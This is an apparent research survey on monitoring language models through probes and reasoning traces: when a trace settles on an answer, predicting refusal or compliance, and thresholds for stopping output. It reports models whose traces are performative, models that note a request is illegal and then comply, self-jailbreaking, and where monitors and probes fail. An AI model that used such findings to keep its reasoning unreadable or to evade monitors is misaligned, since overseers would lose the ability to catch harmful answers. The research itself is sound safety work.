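Uncertainty is different from falsehood. If a model wrongly gives 1935 in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero. If it gives 1921 in five samples and 1922 in the other five, its semantic entropy is 0.69, but it may still write the correct date.

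Uncertainty works best as a sign of error when the model has only one thing to be uncertain about. On trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues found that entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.92. On long factual answers from the same model, entropy fell to 0.74 and the probe to 0.85. A model writing a long answer also has to choose which facts to mention, so it can spread its probabilities over many true continuations.

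Liang and Wang report that entropy and perplexity did no better than chance on long answers, and argue that models are often confidently wrong. But the same measures did clearly better than chance in the other study, so differences in models or methods may partly explain Liang and Wang's result.

Probes seem to detect more than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues tested each probe on text by other models, whose activations it could not read. The AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text by the probe's own model. However, every probe did worse on text by larger models, perhaps because its own model lacked the information needed to check their claims. A probe may also be unable to detect a false claim if its own model makes the same mistake.

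A model can also write a false claim that it has the knowledge to reject. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model has been trained to give a false answer on cue, it is unclear whether the model still represents the answer as false. The paper also questions whether fiction should count as false. A model that writes "Vaccines cause autism" because a user asked for a parody is not mistaken about vaccines. Hallucination probes learn mainly from a model's mistakes, so their success at finding an invented date is weak evidence that they would flag that sentence.

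## When a reasoning trace settles on an answer

A probe for invented dates can respond only once the model has written part of the date. A monitor may have more time when a model reasons before answering, because the model can settle on an answer long before stating it. Suppose a hidden reasoning trace discusses vaccines and autism for twenty paragraphs before reaching a conclusion. If the model settled on that conclusion in the third paragraph, a monitor that could detect this could identify the conclusion seventeen paragraphs early.

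Researchers have mainly measured when a preference settles by scoring the possible answers after every token, or by cutting the trace after each sentence and making the model answer immediately.

### Scoring "yes" against "no" at every token

Zhang and colleagues applied their definition of internal commitment to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. Most of their problems asked whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in a five-line template with the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no".

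After each token, the researchers computed δ, the log-probability of an immediate "yes" minus that of an immediate "no". They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each accepted phrasing to get its probability, then added up the probabilities of the phrasings for each verdict. Suppose that partway through the template, the phrasings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.0037 and those of "no" have 0.0005. Neither is likely to come next, but "yes" is 7.4 times as likely as "no", so δ is 2. That is just enough to count as commitment if the preference lasts until the verdict, and it corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 for "yes" when only the two verdicts are considered.

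The lead is the number of tokens from the point of commitment to the verdict. The table gives average positions and leads for the four versions of the task, along with leads from a later run with stricter formatting.

| Task | Token at which the verdict appears | Lead | Lead in the stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same question, different wording | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
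| Same question, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Raising the margin from 2 to 8 reduced the average leads from 17 to 31 tokens to 14 to 21, so a low threshold doesn't explain them. But a few long leads pull up the averages. In the three even-or-odd tasks, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens.

The template probably explains part of the lead, because the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line above the verdict, only a few tokens before "yes" or "no". If the stricter run kept the same order of lines, its leads of about four tokens may show only that the model had already written its conclusion. The comparison task gives better evidence of early commitment, perhaps because the model can make a good first guess from the sizes of the numbers.

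Letting the model continue from each point would not have shown when it settled on an answer. The researchers always took the most probable token, so any continuation would have reproduced the same trace, and the model would have seemed committed from the first token.

### Why commitment is visible only in hindsight

Whether a preference lasted is clear only once the trace is finished, and many preferences did not last. In the even-or-odd tasks, δ changed sides between two and seven times per trace on average.

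Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that uses only past tokens. It fires when δ reaches 2 in either direction and the last three available scores favour the same side. The rule fired in every trace, usually at about the first token. In the even-or-odd tasks, it matched the eventual verdict 51 or 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. In the comparison task, where the preference changed sides less often, it matched 95 per cent of the time.

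Rules tuned on some traces and tested on others were right 90 to 100 per cent of the time and fired 6 to 18 tokens before the verdict. However, each test used at most 29 traces, and three of the four rules could fire only after at least 65 per cent of the trace had been written. A monitor can judge how far along a trace is when every trace fills in the same five short lines, but not when a trace could stop after one page or ten.

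Tracking δ with a probe would take less computation than scoring every phrasing after every token. Probes trained and tested on the same version of the task estimated δ well, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. When the researchers left the reworded question out of training, the correlation on it fell to about 0.4. Users vary their wording far more than this test did, so such a probe could easily fail in a real product.

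### Cutting the trace after each sentence

Computing δ requires two possible answers with known wordings. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use a method that works for any answer a program can check. They cut a trace after sentence i, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and prompt the model with "Therefore, the final answer is". They record the answer and p_i, the probability of its first token. They measure p₀ before any reasoning and p_n after the whole trace.

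If p_i is above the midpoint between p₀ and p_n, the model has a guess at that sentence. The guess is final if it matches the answer after the whole trace, and intermediate otherwise. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, which is the i that maximizes

p_i − p_{i−1}.

Suppose p₀ through p₅ for a five-sentence trace are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90. The largest rise, 0.55, comes at the third sentence, so the boundary is there. Finding it also requires the finished trace, since a larger rise could come later.

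Confidence in the answer usually rises in one jump. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The point where a trace settled on an answer depended mainly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Confidence then stayed above the midpoint for the rest of the trace.

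These figures leave out many traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces where the model answered correctly without reasoning, which removes easy questions on which the model may have settled before its first sentence. They also dropped traces where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5, which removes nearly every trace that ended in a wrong answer. Finally, they dropped traces where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 both begin with "4". This affected about 9 per cent of traces overall, but 57 per cent of Gemma's traces on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The boundary positions therefore describe traces where the model needed reasoning to reach the correct answer.

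Before the boundary, a model can be confident in an answer that it later abandons. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, intermediate guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Traces with such guesses were more than twice as long as those without. Separate traces for the same problem tended to pass through the same guesses, so a monitor that acted on the first confident answer could make the same mistake every time a user asked that question.

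The wording of a trace barely distinguishes text before the boundary from text after it. Sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it.

### Corrupting the text on either side of the boundary

If the answer is fixed at the boundary, damaging the text after it should rarely change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 by changing some of the numbers by up to five and then making the model answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

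| Share of numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 61 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 27 per cent | 72 per cent |

The two columns are not a fair comparison. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so no later text could correct the errors. When they changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the intact reasoning before it.

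The later text has some influence, because corrupting half its numbers changed 28 per cent of the answers. The researchers call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. They add that the steps may serve other purposes, such as calibrating the model's confidence.

### Probes for the boundary

Forcing an answer after every sentence would be too slow for a live monitor, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations instead. At the end of each sentence, a probe predicts whether the model has no guess, an intermediate guess or its final one. The probe fires after two "final" predictions in a row. They trained the probes on problems from MATH-500 and tested them on other problems from that set and on three other datasets.

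| Model and test data | Detected | Fired early | Missed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, other datasets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% |
| gemma-4-26B, MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| gemma-4-26B, other datasets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, other datasets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% |

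The paper describes a detection as a firing within two sentences of the boundary. But most of the detection rates are close to the share of cases left after subtracting the early and missed ones, so they seem to count any firing after the boundary, however late. The delays, which appear to be shares of the trace, also suggest this. With Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, the typical delay was about a fifth of the trace, and the probe fired on the exact sentence only 4 per cent of the time. The Gemma result is uncertain too, because an appendix gives a detection rate of 95 per cent for that model's best probe.

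A late firing delays a monitor, whereas an early one may make it act on a tentative answer that the model is about to change. In about one in five traces on one dataset, the Qwen probe fired early.

Waiting for more evidence helps here, as it does with monitors that read the text. On MATH-500, ending the reasoning at the gpt-oss-20b probe's first "final" prediction kept 89 per cent of the model's usual accuracy and saved 39 per cent of the tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98 per cent of the accuracy and saved 26 per cent of the tokens.

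### A forced answer can differ from the eventual one

Both measurements show what the model would answer now, which may differ from its answer at the end of the trace. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) separates the probability that an answer forced now is correct from the probability that the trace will end in a correct answer. For example, two traces can each have a 50 per cent chance of ending correctly, although a forced answer would be right 75 per cent of the time in one and 25 per cent in the other. This distinction is close to the one between internal and predictive commitment, except that it concerns correct answers only.

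In one experiment, researchers found 90 points where a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already gave the correct answer to a mathematics problem. At each point, they added a sentence to the trace claiming to have found an error and giving a wrong answer. When they made the model answer immediately, it was correct 32 per cent of the time and gave the planted answer 64 per cent of the time. When they let it continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the planted sentence.

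The planted sentence came from outside the model and right before the forced answer, so a doubt the model raises itself may have less effect. The result still shows that a forced answer can change completely while the probable outcome hardly changes.

Without such interference, correct answers usually survived. Zhou and colleagues sampled four new continuations from each of 379 points where the model had a correct answer, and all four kept it at 348 of those points. The exceptions were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended in a wrong answer, only 48 per cent of the new continuations kept the correct one. A forced answer looks the same whether the original trace ended correctly or not, so it can't show whether the model will keep that answer.

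### Addition, where the answer settles late

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that models committed to an answer much later when adding numbers of four or six digits. The study used three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of its training. Each version wrote traces for the same 77 problems, then answered from partial traces written by itself and by the other two. An answer counted as settled at a given point only if it was correct there and at every later point tested.

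Halfway through the traces, between 0 and 19 per cent of answers had settled, depending on which version wrote the trace, which one read it and how long the numbers were. After 80 per cent of the trace, only 0 to 44 per cent had settled, and by the end 40 to 84 per cent had.

The models could often give the correct sum before any reasoning. Their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered near the end. Dalton suggests that partial results in the trace may bias a forced answer towards them while the model retains the information needed for the full answer. That would fit the planted-sentence experiment, in which the forced answer was also a poor predictor of the final one.

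Part of the disagreement with *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* comes from the definitions. Suppose researchers force an answer at ten evenly spaced points, and the answer is wrong at the first four, correct at the next three, wrong at the eighth and correct at the last two. Dalton's definition puts commitment at the ninth point. The commitment boundary would probably fall at the fifth, if that is where confidence jumped. Zhang and colleagues' definition can also count a trace that ends in a wrong answer as committed, which Dalton's never does.

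The choice of problems also matters. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, but Dalton kept them, and accuracy on those questions can fall before it recovers. A long sum is also incomplete until the model has worked through every column, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Dalton chose a version of Olmo trained to be brief, so its traces probably contain less rechecking after the sum is done. If little text follows the answer, the model must commit late as a share of the trace.

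Requiring an answer to survive every later test is closer to what "settled" should mean for a monitor. But this is even harder to check live, because one dip near the end resets the result.

### Reasoning written after the answer is decodable

A model may already be strongly confident in its final answer but keep writing without revealing it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this performative reasoning in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions, using three methods to predict the final answer from a partial trace. The first was a probe that combined activations from all the text so far. The second forced the model to answer at that point. The third had Gemini 2.5 Flash read only the text, with the option to reply that the trace had not yet indicated an answer.

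On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and Gemini reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers measured the gap as the difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement along the trace, so zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because being allowed to give no answer made Gemini less likely to solve the question itself, while the probe always had to choose an answer.

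In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 90 per cent. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

A question about Python shows the opposite. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90 per cent, but the model then identified a difference between two versions of the language and changed its answer. A monitor with a 90 per cent threshold would have acted on the abandoned answer.

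A trace full of "wait" probably comes from an uncertain model, but a particular "wait" is little help in predicting whether the answer is about to change. In 215 of 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. Those traces had fewer than half as many reconsiderations and similar turns per step as the rest. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model expressed doubt and when its internal preference shifted. This may be why Scalena and colleagues saw the same hedging words on both sides of the boundary.

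In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in nine models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the model's activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average, ranging from 4 to 92 per cent across combinations of model and benchmark.

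In 58.0 per cent of about 168,000 mismatches, the internal probability hardly changed. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret these steps as text written after the answer had settled, but their definition could also include steps where the text had stated the answer and the internal probability stayed low. Their interventions are stronger evidence for their interpretation. Replacing the text of steps that showed only this type of mismatch left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting at a random step.

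They also found that the text and the internal signal matched least in the settings where reasoning improved accuracy most. That seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, where the text matched the probe best on hard questions. But the correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one planning benchmark, so it is weak evidence that the most useful traces are the least informative.

### Settling on a wrong answer

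The eight runs in which Zhang and colleagues' model settled on a wrong answer came from the comparison task, where 10 of 64 runs ended in a wrong answer. Of the 62 runs in which the model settled, 13 per cent were wrong, compared with 16 per cent of all runs, so knowing that it had settled barely changed the chance of an error. The model settled later in the wrong runs, about 19 tokens before the verdict compared with 33 in the correct ones, and with a smaller final margin. That difference might help a monitor, but eight runs are too few to rely on.

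*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found the same problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the model had got wrong and scored the options at five points in each trace. In 33.8 per cent of these errors, the wrong option was already ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead. The figure counts any lead, however small. It covers only errors, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers settle earlier or later than right ones.

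Dalton's measure and the one from Li, Yang and colleagues take correctness into account, but only because the researchers already had the correct answers. Without those answers, a live monitor can at best predict what the model will say. If a trace settles on 1935 as the year Banting discovered insulin, the model will probably write 1935, but the monitor needs another source to detect the error.

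The signal is more useful when the operator knows in advance which answer would be bad. An operator who knows that vaccines do not cause autism can treat a settled "yes" to "Do vaccines cause autism?" as a warning before the model writes the claim. The same applies when the model is deciding whether to comply with a dangerous request, because the operator already knows that complying would be bad.

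## When a reasoning trace settles whether the answer will be harmful

Suppose a user asks a model how to poison someone's food. If the model reasons before it answers, a monitor can read the trace and try to predict whether the model will refuse or comply, perhaps in time to stop the answer before it begins.

Looking for harmful sentences in the trace does not reliably predict a harmful answer, because models often consider a harmful course and then refuse. In an example from *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the small open model GLM-Z1-9B was asked about poison. It went through kinds of poison, doses and ways to hide the taste, then refused and suggested calling the emergency services. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes a model that considered finding a secluded place for a fight, then advised the user against fighting. If the product shows users the trace, they see the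 harmful content despite the refusal.

A model can raise safety concerns in its trace and still give a harmful answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, show a model noting that a task is illegal and that it should not respond, then giving the instructions anyway. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes models that recognize a request as highly risky but still answer it, adding a warning. In general, a trace may not show what drives the answer.

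### How much a harmful paragraph reveals

In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 then labelled each paragraph of 87 reasoning traces. The label "harmful" covers exploring or helping with the request, "safe" covers refusing or steering away from harm, and "question" covers asking whether the request might be unsafe.

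| Paragraph label | In 49 traces with a safe answer | In 38 traces with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 177 (39%) | 421 (80%) |
| Safe | 100 (22%) | 28 (5%) |
| Question | 69 (15%) | 23 (4%) |
| Neutral | 110 (24%) | 51 (10%) |

Harmful paragraphs were only about twice as common in traces that led to unsafe answers as in those that led to safe ones. If a monitor starts with even odds and reads one random paragraph, a harmful label should raise the chance of an unsafe answer to about two in three. A safe label is stronger evidence and should lower the chance to about one in five. Reading more paragraphs helps, but less than these figures suggest, because paragraphs in the same trace tend to resemble each other.

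### Text monitors and probes on the same traces

Chan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict from a harmful prompt and a complete reasoning trace whether the answer would be safe. Most of their tests used s1.1-7B, a model whose training on mathematics and science problems had weakened its refusals. Most of its answers were unsafe, so the researchers scored each monitor on how well it found the safe ones. The table gives each monitor's F1 for safe answers, out of 100, on three sets of harmful requests.

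| Monitor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Text classifier trained on the traces | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Each benchmark's own harm classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

In a smaller test, the probe, trained on 100 examples, also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. The students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

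The probe's advantage was less clear on two DeepSeek distilled models. It still had the highest F1, but on a measure that doesn't depend on the monitor's threshold, the best text classifier matched it on one model and beat it on the other (61 to 54).

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, made a similar comparison on seven reasoning models, using stronger language models to read the traces. The best of these language models averaged an AUC of 0.82. A probe on the activations of one token at the end of the trace, like Chan and colleagues' probe, averaged 0.86 when trained on the model's own traces. Probes that combined activations from many tokens averaged 0.95 to 0.96. Most of the probes' advantage over the language models therefore came from using activations from the whole trace, since scores can vary widely from one token to the next.

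Probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on one safety dataset and tested them on another, the AUC fell below chance on two Gemma models, to 0.31 and 0.46. Adding measures of how the probe's score changed along the trace raised these figures to 0.80 and 0.84. The probes also missed most of the harmful answers that followed safe-looking traces, where a supplement to a text monitor is most needed. They caught only about 40 per cent of these answers at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

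### Predicting the answer from part of the trace

Chan and colleagues tested how early their probe can make predictions by applying it to partial traces from s1.1-7B. F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They estimate that a monitor needs about half the trace to make a reliable prediction.

They also found that probes trained on complete traces predicted the eventual answer from partial ones better than probes trained specifically for early prediction. They take this as a sign that the model largely settles on refusing or complying early. But F1 kept rising until the end of the trace, and later text should add little if nearly every outcome is settled early. Part of that rise may occur only because the probe works better on traces that resemble the complete ones it was trained on.

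In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. The probe reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 in tests of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. The word at that position was almost no help, so the predictive information must come from what the model had computed while reading the prompt.

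Showing that a model's answer is settled at a given point in its reasoning trace requires sampling continuations from that point. An accurate prediction is not enough, because models usually refuse blatant requests, and a probe that detects how blatant a request is could predict the answer well even if the answer is settled later.

### Eight answers from each partial trace

Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

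4q(1 − q).

This score is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven refuse and one complies, it is 4 × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.44. The average score was already below 0.2 when the trace was cut at 20 per cent, and it fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace.

The measure alone does not support that conclusion, because it only compares answers from the same cut. If all eight answers were refusals at 20 per cent and all eight were compliant at 60 per cent, the disagreement would be zero at both points even though the decision had reversed. As with mathematical answers, the answer a model gives when forced to stop early can differ from the one it would give after finishing its reasoning.

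A second experiment tests for reversals more directly. Three language models labelled each sentence in a set of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15 and 34 per cent of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one swing between refusal and compliance. Ri and colleagues then sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and about three-quarters came when at least 95 per cent of the answers already agreed. This looks like the performative reasoning that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions.

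The other 8 to 29 per cent of swings changed how often the model refused, nearly always in the direction the text suggested. A monitor that ignored all swings in a trace would miss these.

### With and without reasoning

If the trace makes no difference, a model should respond the same way without one. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and labelled each set "refuse" or "comply" by majority. The two labels matched for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. When the labels differed, three of the models mostly moved towards compliance, on harmful and harmless prompts alike, while GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusal.

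So most of these decisions don't depend on the trace, but a majority label can stay the same even when the refusal rate changes a lot. If a prompt got 31 refusals out of 32 without reasoning and 17 out of 32 with it, its label would still be "refuse", but the user's chance of getting a harmful answer would have risen from 3 per cent to 47 per cent. In the least stable case, three in ten prompts changed label, which is a lot if some of those requests are dangerous.

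Reasoning affects safety more in some models than in others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, tested three DeepSeek distilled models on WildJailbreak, a set of requests designed to get around safety training. The models were much less safe with reasoning switched on than with it off, so their reasoning often seems to turn a likely refusal into compliance.

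### Prompts that could go either way

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point in a trace where the outcome is decided. To find prompts where the trace clearly mattered, they sampled five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each trace. They kept prompts on which different traces led to different outcomes but answers from the same trace nearly always agreed. On 32 of these prompts per model, they cut traces after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times from each cut. This tests predictive commitment better than forcing an answer at the cut, because the remaining reasoning can still change the outcome.

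In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first few sentences of the trace usually determined whether the answer would be harmful, and often the first sentence alone did. One prompt asked for help with identity theft and stolen credit cards. The model refused in all 15 attempts when the trace began with the observation that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", but nearly always complied when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". The same openings had similar effects on another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

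Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the outcome in GPT-OSS-20B settled gradually over the trace, but Ri and colleagues found little disagreement in the same model after a fifth of the trace. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, including many that the model would always refuse or always answer, while Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model would sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. Forcing answers at each cut may also have made the outcome look more settled.

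### Turning away from refusal

Some models appear to abandon a refusal at the end of their reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every point in a trace. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the trace and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which had better safety training, showed little or no drop.

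The high score may reflect the harmful topic rather than a coming refusal. The probe learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harmful topics. On that reading, the model detected the harmful topic throughout but was never committed to refusing.

Other results do suggest that something late in the reasoning suppresses refusal. Yin and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads pushed the refusal score down at the end. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. Disabling some of these heads cut the success rate of attacks on poorly aligned models to below 10 per cent. Ending the reasoning early also made refusals more common, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the distilled models are safer without reasoning.

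A reasoning trace can turn toward a harmful answer without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained only on harmless reasoning tasks can reason their way out of refusing ordinary harmful requests, partly by coming to treat the request as less harmful. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely prevented this.

### Turning towards refusal

Kim and colleagues looked at what came just before the first safe paragraph in a trace. Paragraphs in which the model questioned the request were the most likely to be followed immediately by a safe one. The questioning may have caused the shift, or a model that is already likely to refuse may also be more likely to question the request.

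Inserting a reminder into traces from the same DeepSeek model raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53 to 90 per cent. This shows that text added partway through can change the outcome, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the model's own questions. The reminder began by asking whether the request was harmful, but it then listed more than a dozen kinds of harmful content and told the model not to respond to any of them. It also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 4 to 19 per cent.

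Ri and colleagues tried a version that only asked the model to reconsider whether the request might involve harmful content. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, compliance with harmful requests fell from 71 to 33 per cent, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 21 to 45 per cent. In Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell only from 87 to 81 per cent. The question could therefore change many of Olmo's decisions, but it seems to have made the model more cautious in general rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

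Kim and colleagues inserted their reminder when the model was unusually sure of its next token, as measured by low entropy. They interpret this as the moment when the model commits to its decision. But a model can be sure of its next token without having settled whether to refuse, so low entropy is a poor sign that it has committed to an outcome.

### Which decisions stay open

In the four models that Ri and colleagues studied, whether the answer will be harmful is mostly settled early on typical sets of test prompts. It more often stays open on borderline prompts, for example in GPT-OSS-20B, and on jailbreaks in the DeepSeek distilled models. An average over all prompts hides this difference because prompts that always get the same response outnumber those whose response varies.

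Monitoring reasoning traces is most useful for contested prompts, where the model complies after some traces and refuses after others. If a model would comply with a request whatever it wrote in its trace, a monitor could predict that from the prompt alone, and the trace would add no information.

On those prompts, even an early prediction of the answer may still have to wait until the reasoning has begun. The identity theft request did not determine how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would respond, but the first sentence of its reasoning trace nearly did, so a monitor could predict the answer after reading that sentence. With GPT-OSS-20B, a monitor would often have to read more of the trace, much as Scalena and colleagues found for that model's answers to mathematics problems.

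These studies sampled repeatedly from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of those models had little safety training. The largest current models may use their reasoning differently, especially if their developers trained them to reason about safety rules. The experiments also measured only whether a model refused or complied. A model asked whether vaccines cause autism has no reason to refuse, so a probe for refusal would not reveal whether the model was about to give a false answer.

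## Choosing when a monitor should act

A monitor's score can show how likely a text is to end up harmful, but whether to stop the text also depends on how bad it would be to stop a harmless text or to let a harmful one continue.

Suppose the finished text will be harmful or false with probability p. Let F be the cost of stopping harmless text and M the cost of letting harm through. Stopping is a mistake only if the text would have been harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Letting the text through is a mistake only if it turns out harmful, so that costs pM on average. Stopping is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

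p > F/(F + M).

If stopping harmless text is as bad as letting harm through, the monitor should stop the text when the probability of harm is above 50 per cent. If letting harm through is 49 times worse, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. A false alarm can also be the worse mistake. *Project Hermes* (2026), a paper on health alerts from wearable devices, weights a false migraine alert at 5 and a missed one at 3, because false alerts cause anxiety and needless medication. By the same rule, the device should alert only when the probability of a migraine is above 62.5 per cent.

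Waiting for predictive commitment with ε = 0.01 would make sense only if cutting off a harmless answer were 99 times worse than letting a harmful one through.

The probability also has to be accurate for the product's traffic. About 44 per cent of the responses in FineHarm, the dataset behind the Streaming Content Monitor, are harmful. If a score of 0.9 is accurate for that mix, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 1 per cent in a product where one response in a thousand is harmful.

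### What one more clause is worth

The rule compares only stopping the text with letting it through, but a monitor with a buffer can also hold it. Suppose "Vaccines cause autism" is still hidden from the user, with F = 1 and M = 2. The threshold is one third, and the hypothetical probability used earlier for this prefix was 0.40, so under the rule the monitor should stop.

Holding the text for a few more words is better than stopping or releasing it immediately. With the earlier numbers, a full stop comes next a third of the time and raises the probability to 0.85, so the monitor stops the text, with an expected loss of 0.15. Otherwise the probability falls to 0.175 on average, and the monitor releases the text, with an expected loss of 0.35. The average loss is about 0.28, compared with 0.60 for stopping immediately and 0.80 for releasing immediately. Holding is therefore worthwhile unless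 the delay adds a loss of more than about 0.32, roughly a third of the loss from wrongly stopping an answer.

In general, let L(p) be the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F, p′ the probability after the next clause, and w the cost of the delay. The value of waiting is

L(p) − E[L(p′)] − w.

Before subtracting w, the gain from waiting is never negative, because the monitor can always ignore the new clause. It is zero if nothing in the next clause could change the decision. If the clause would settle the matter completely, the monitor should hold the text whenever p is between w/M and 1 − w/F. With w = 0.05, that range is 0.025 to 0.95. Real clauses settle less of the matter, so the actual range is narrower.

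*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) uses a similar trade-off to decide when to warn that a dialogue or an AI agent's task will fail. Its objective rewards a correct prediction and penalizes each step of delay. A simple cutoff on the predicted probability performed well.

This calculation assumes that the user can't see the text during the wait. Suppose a model has written "Her home address is", with a 30 per cent chance that the address follows, and let F = 1 and M = 49. If the text is hidden, waiting only delays the response. If the product streams every token and the whole address appears before the next check, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 49, or 14.7, compared with 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, from stopping immediately.

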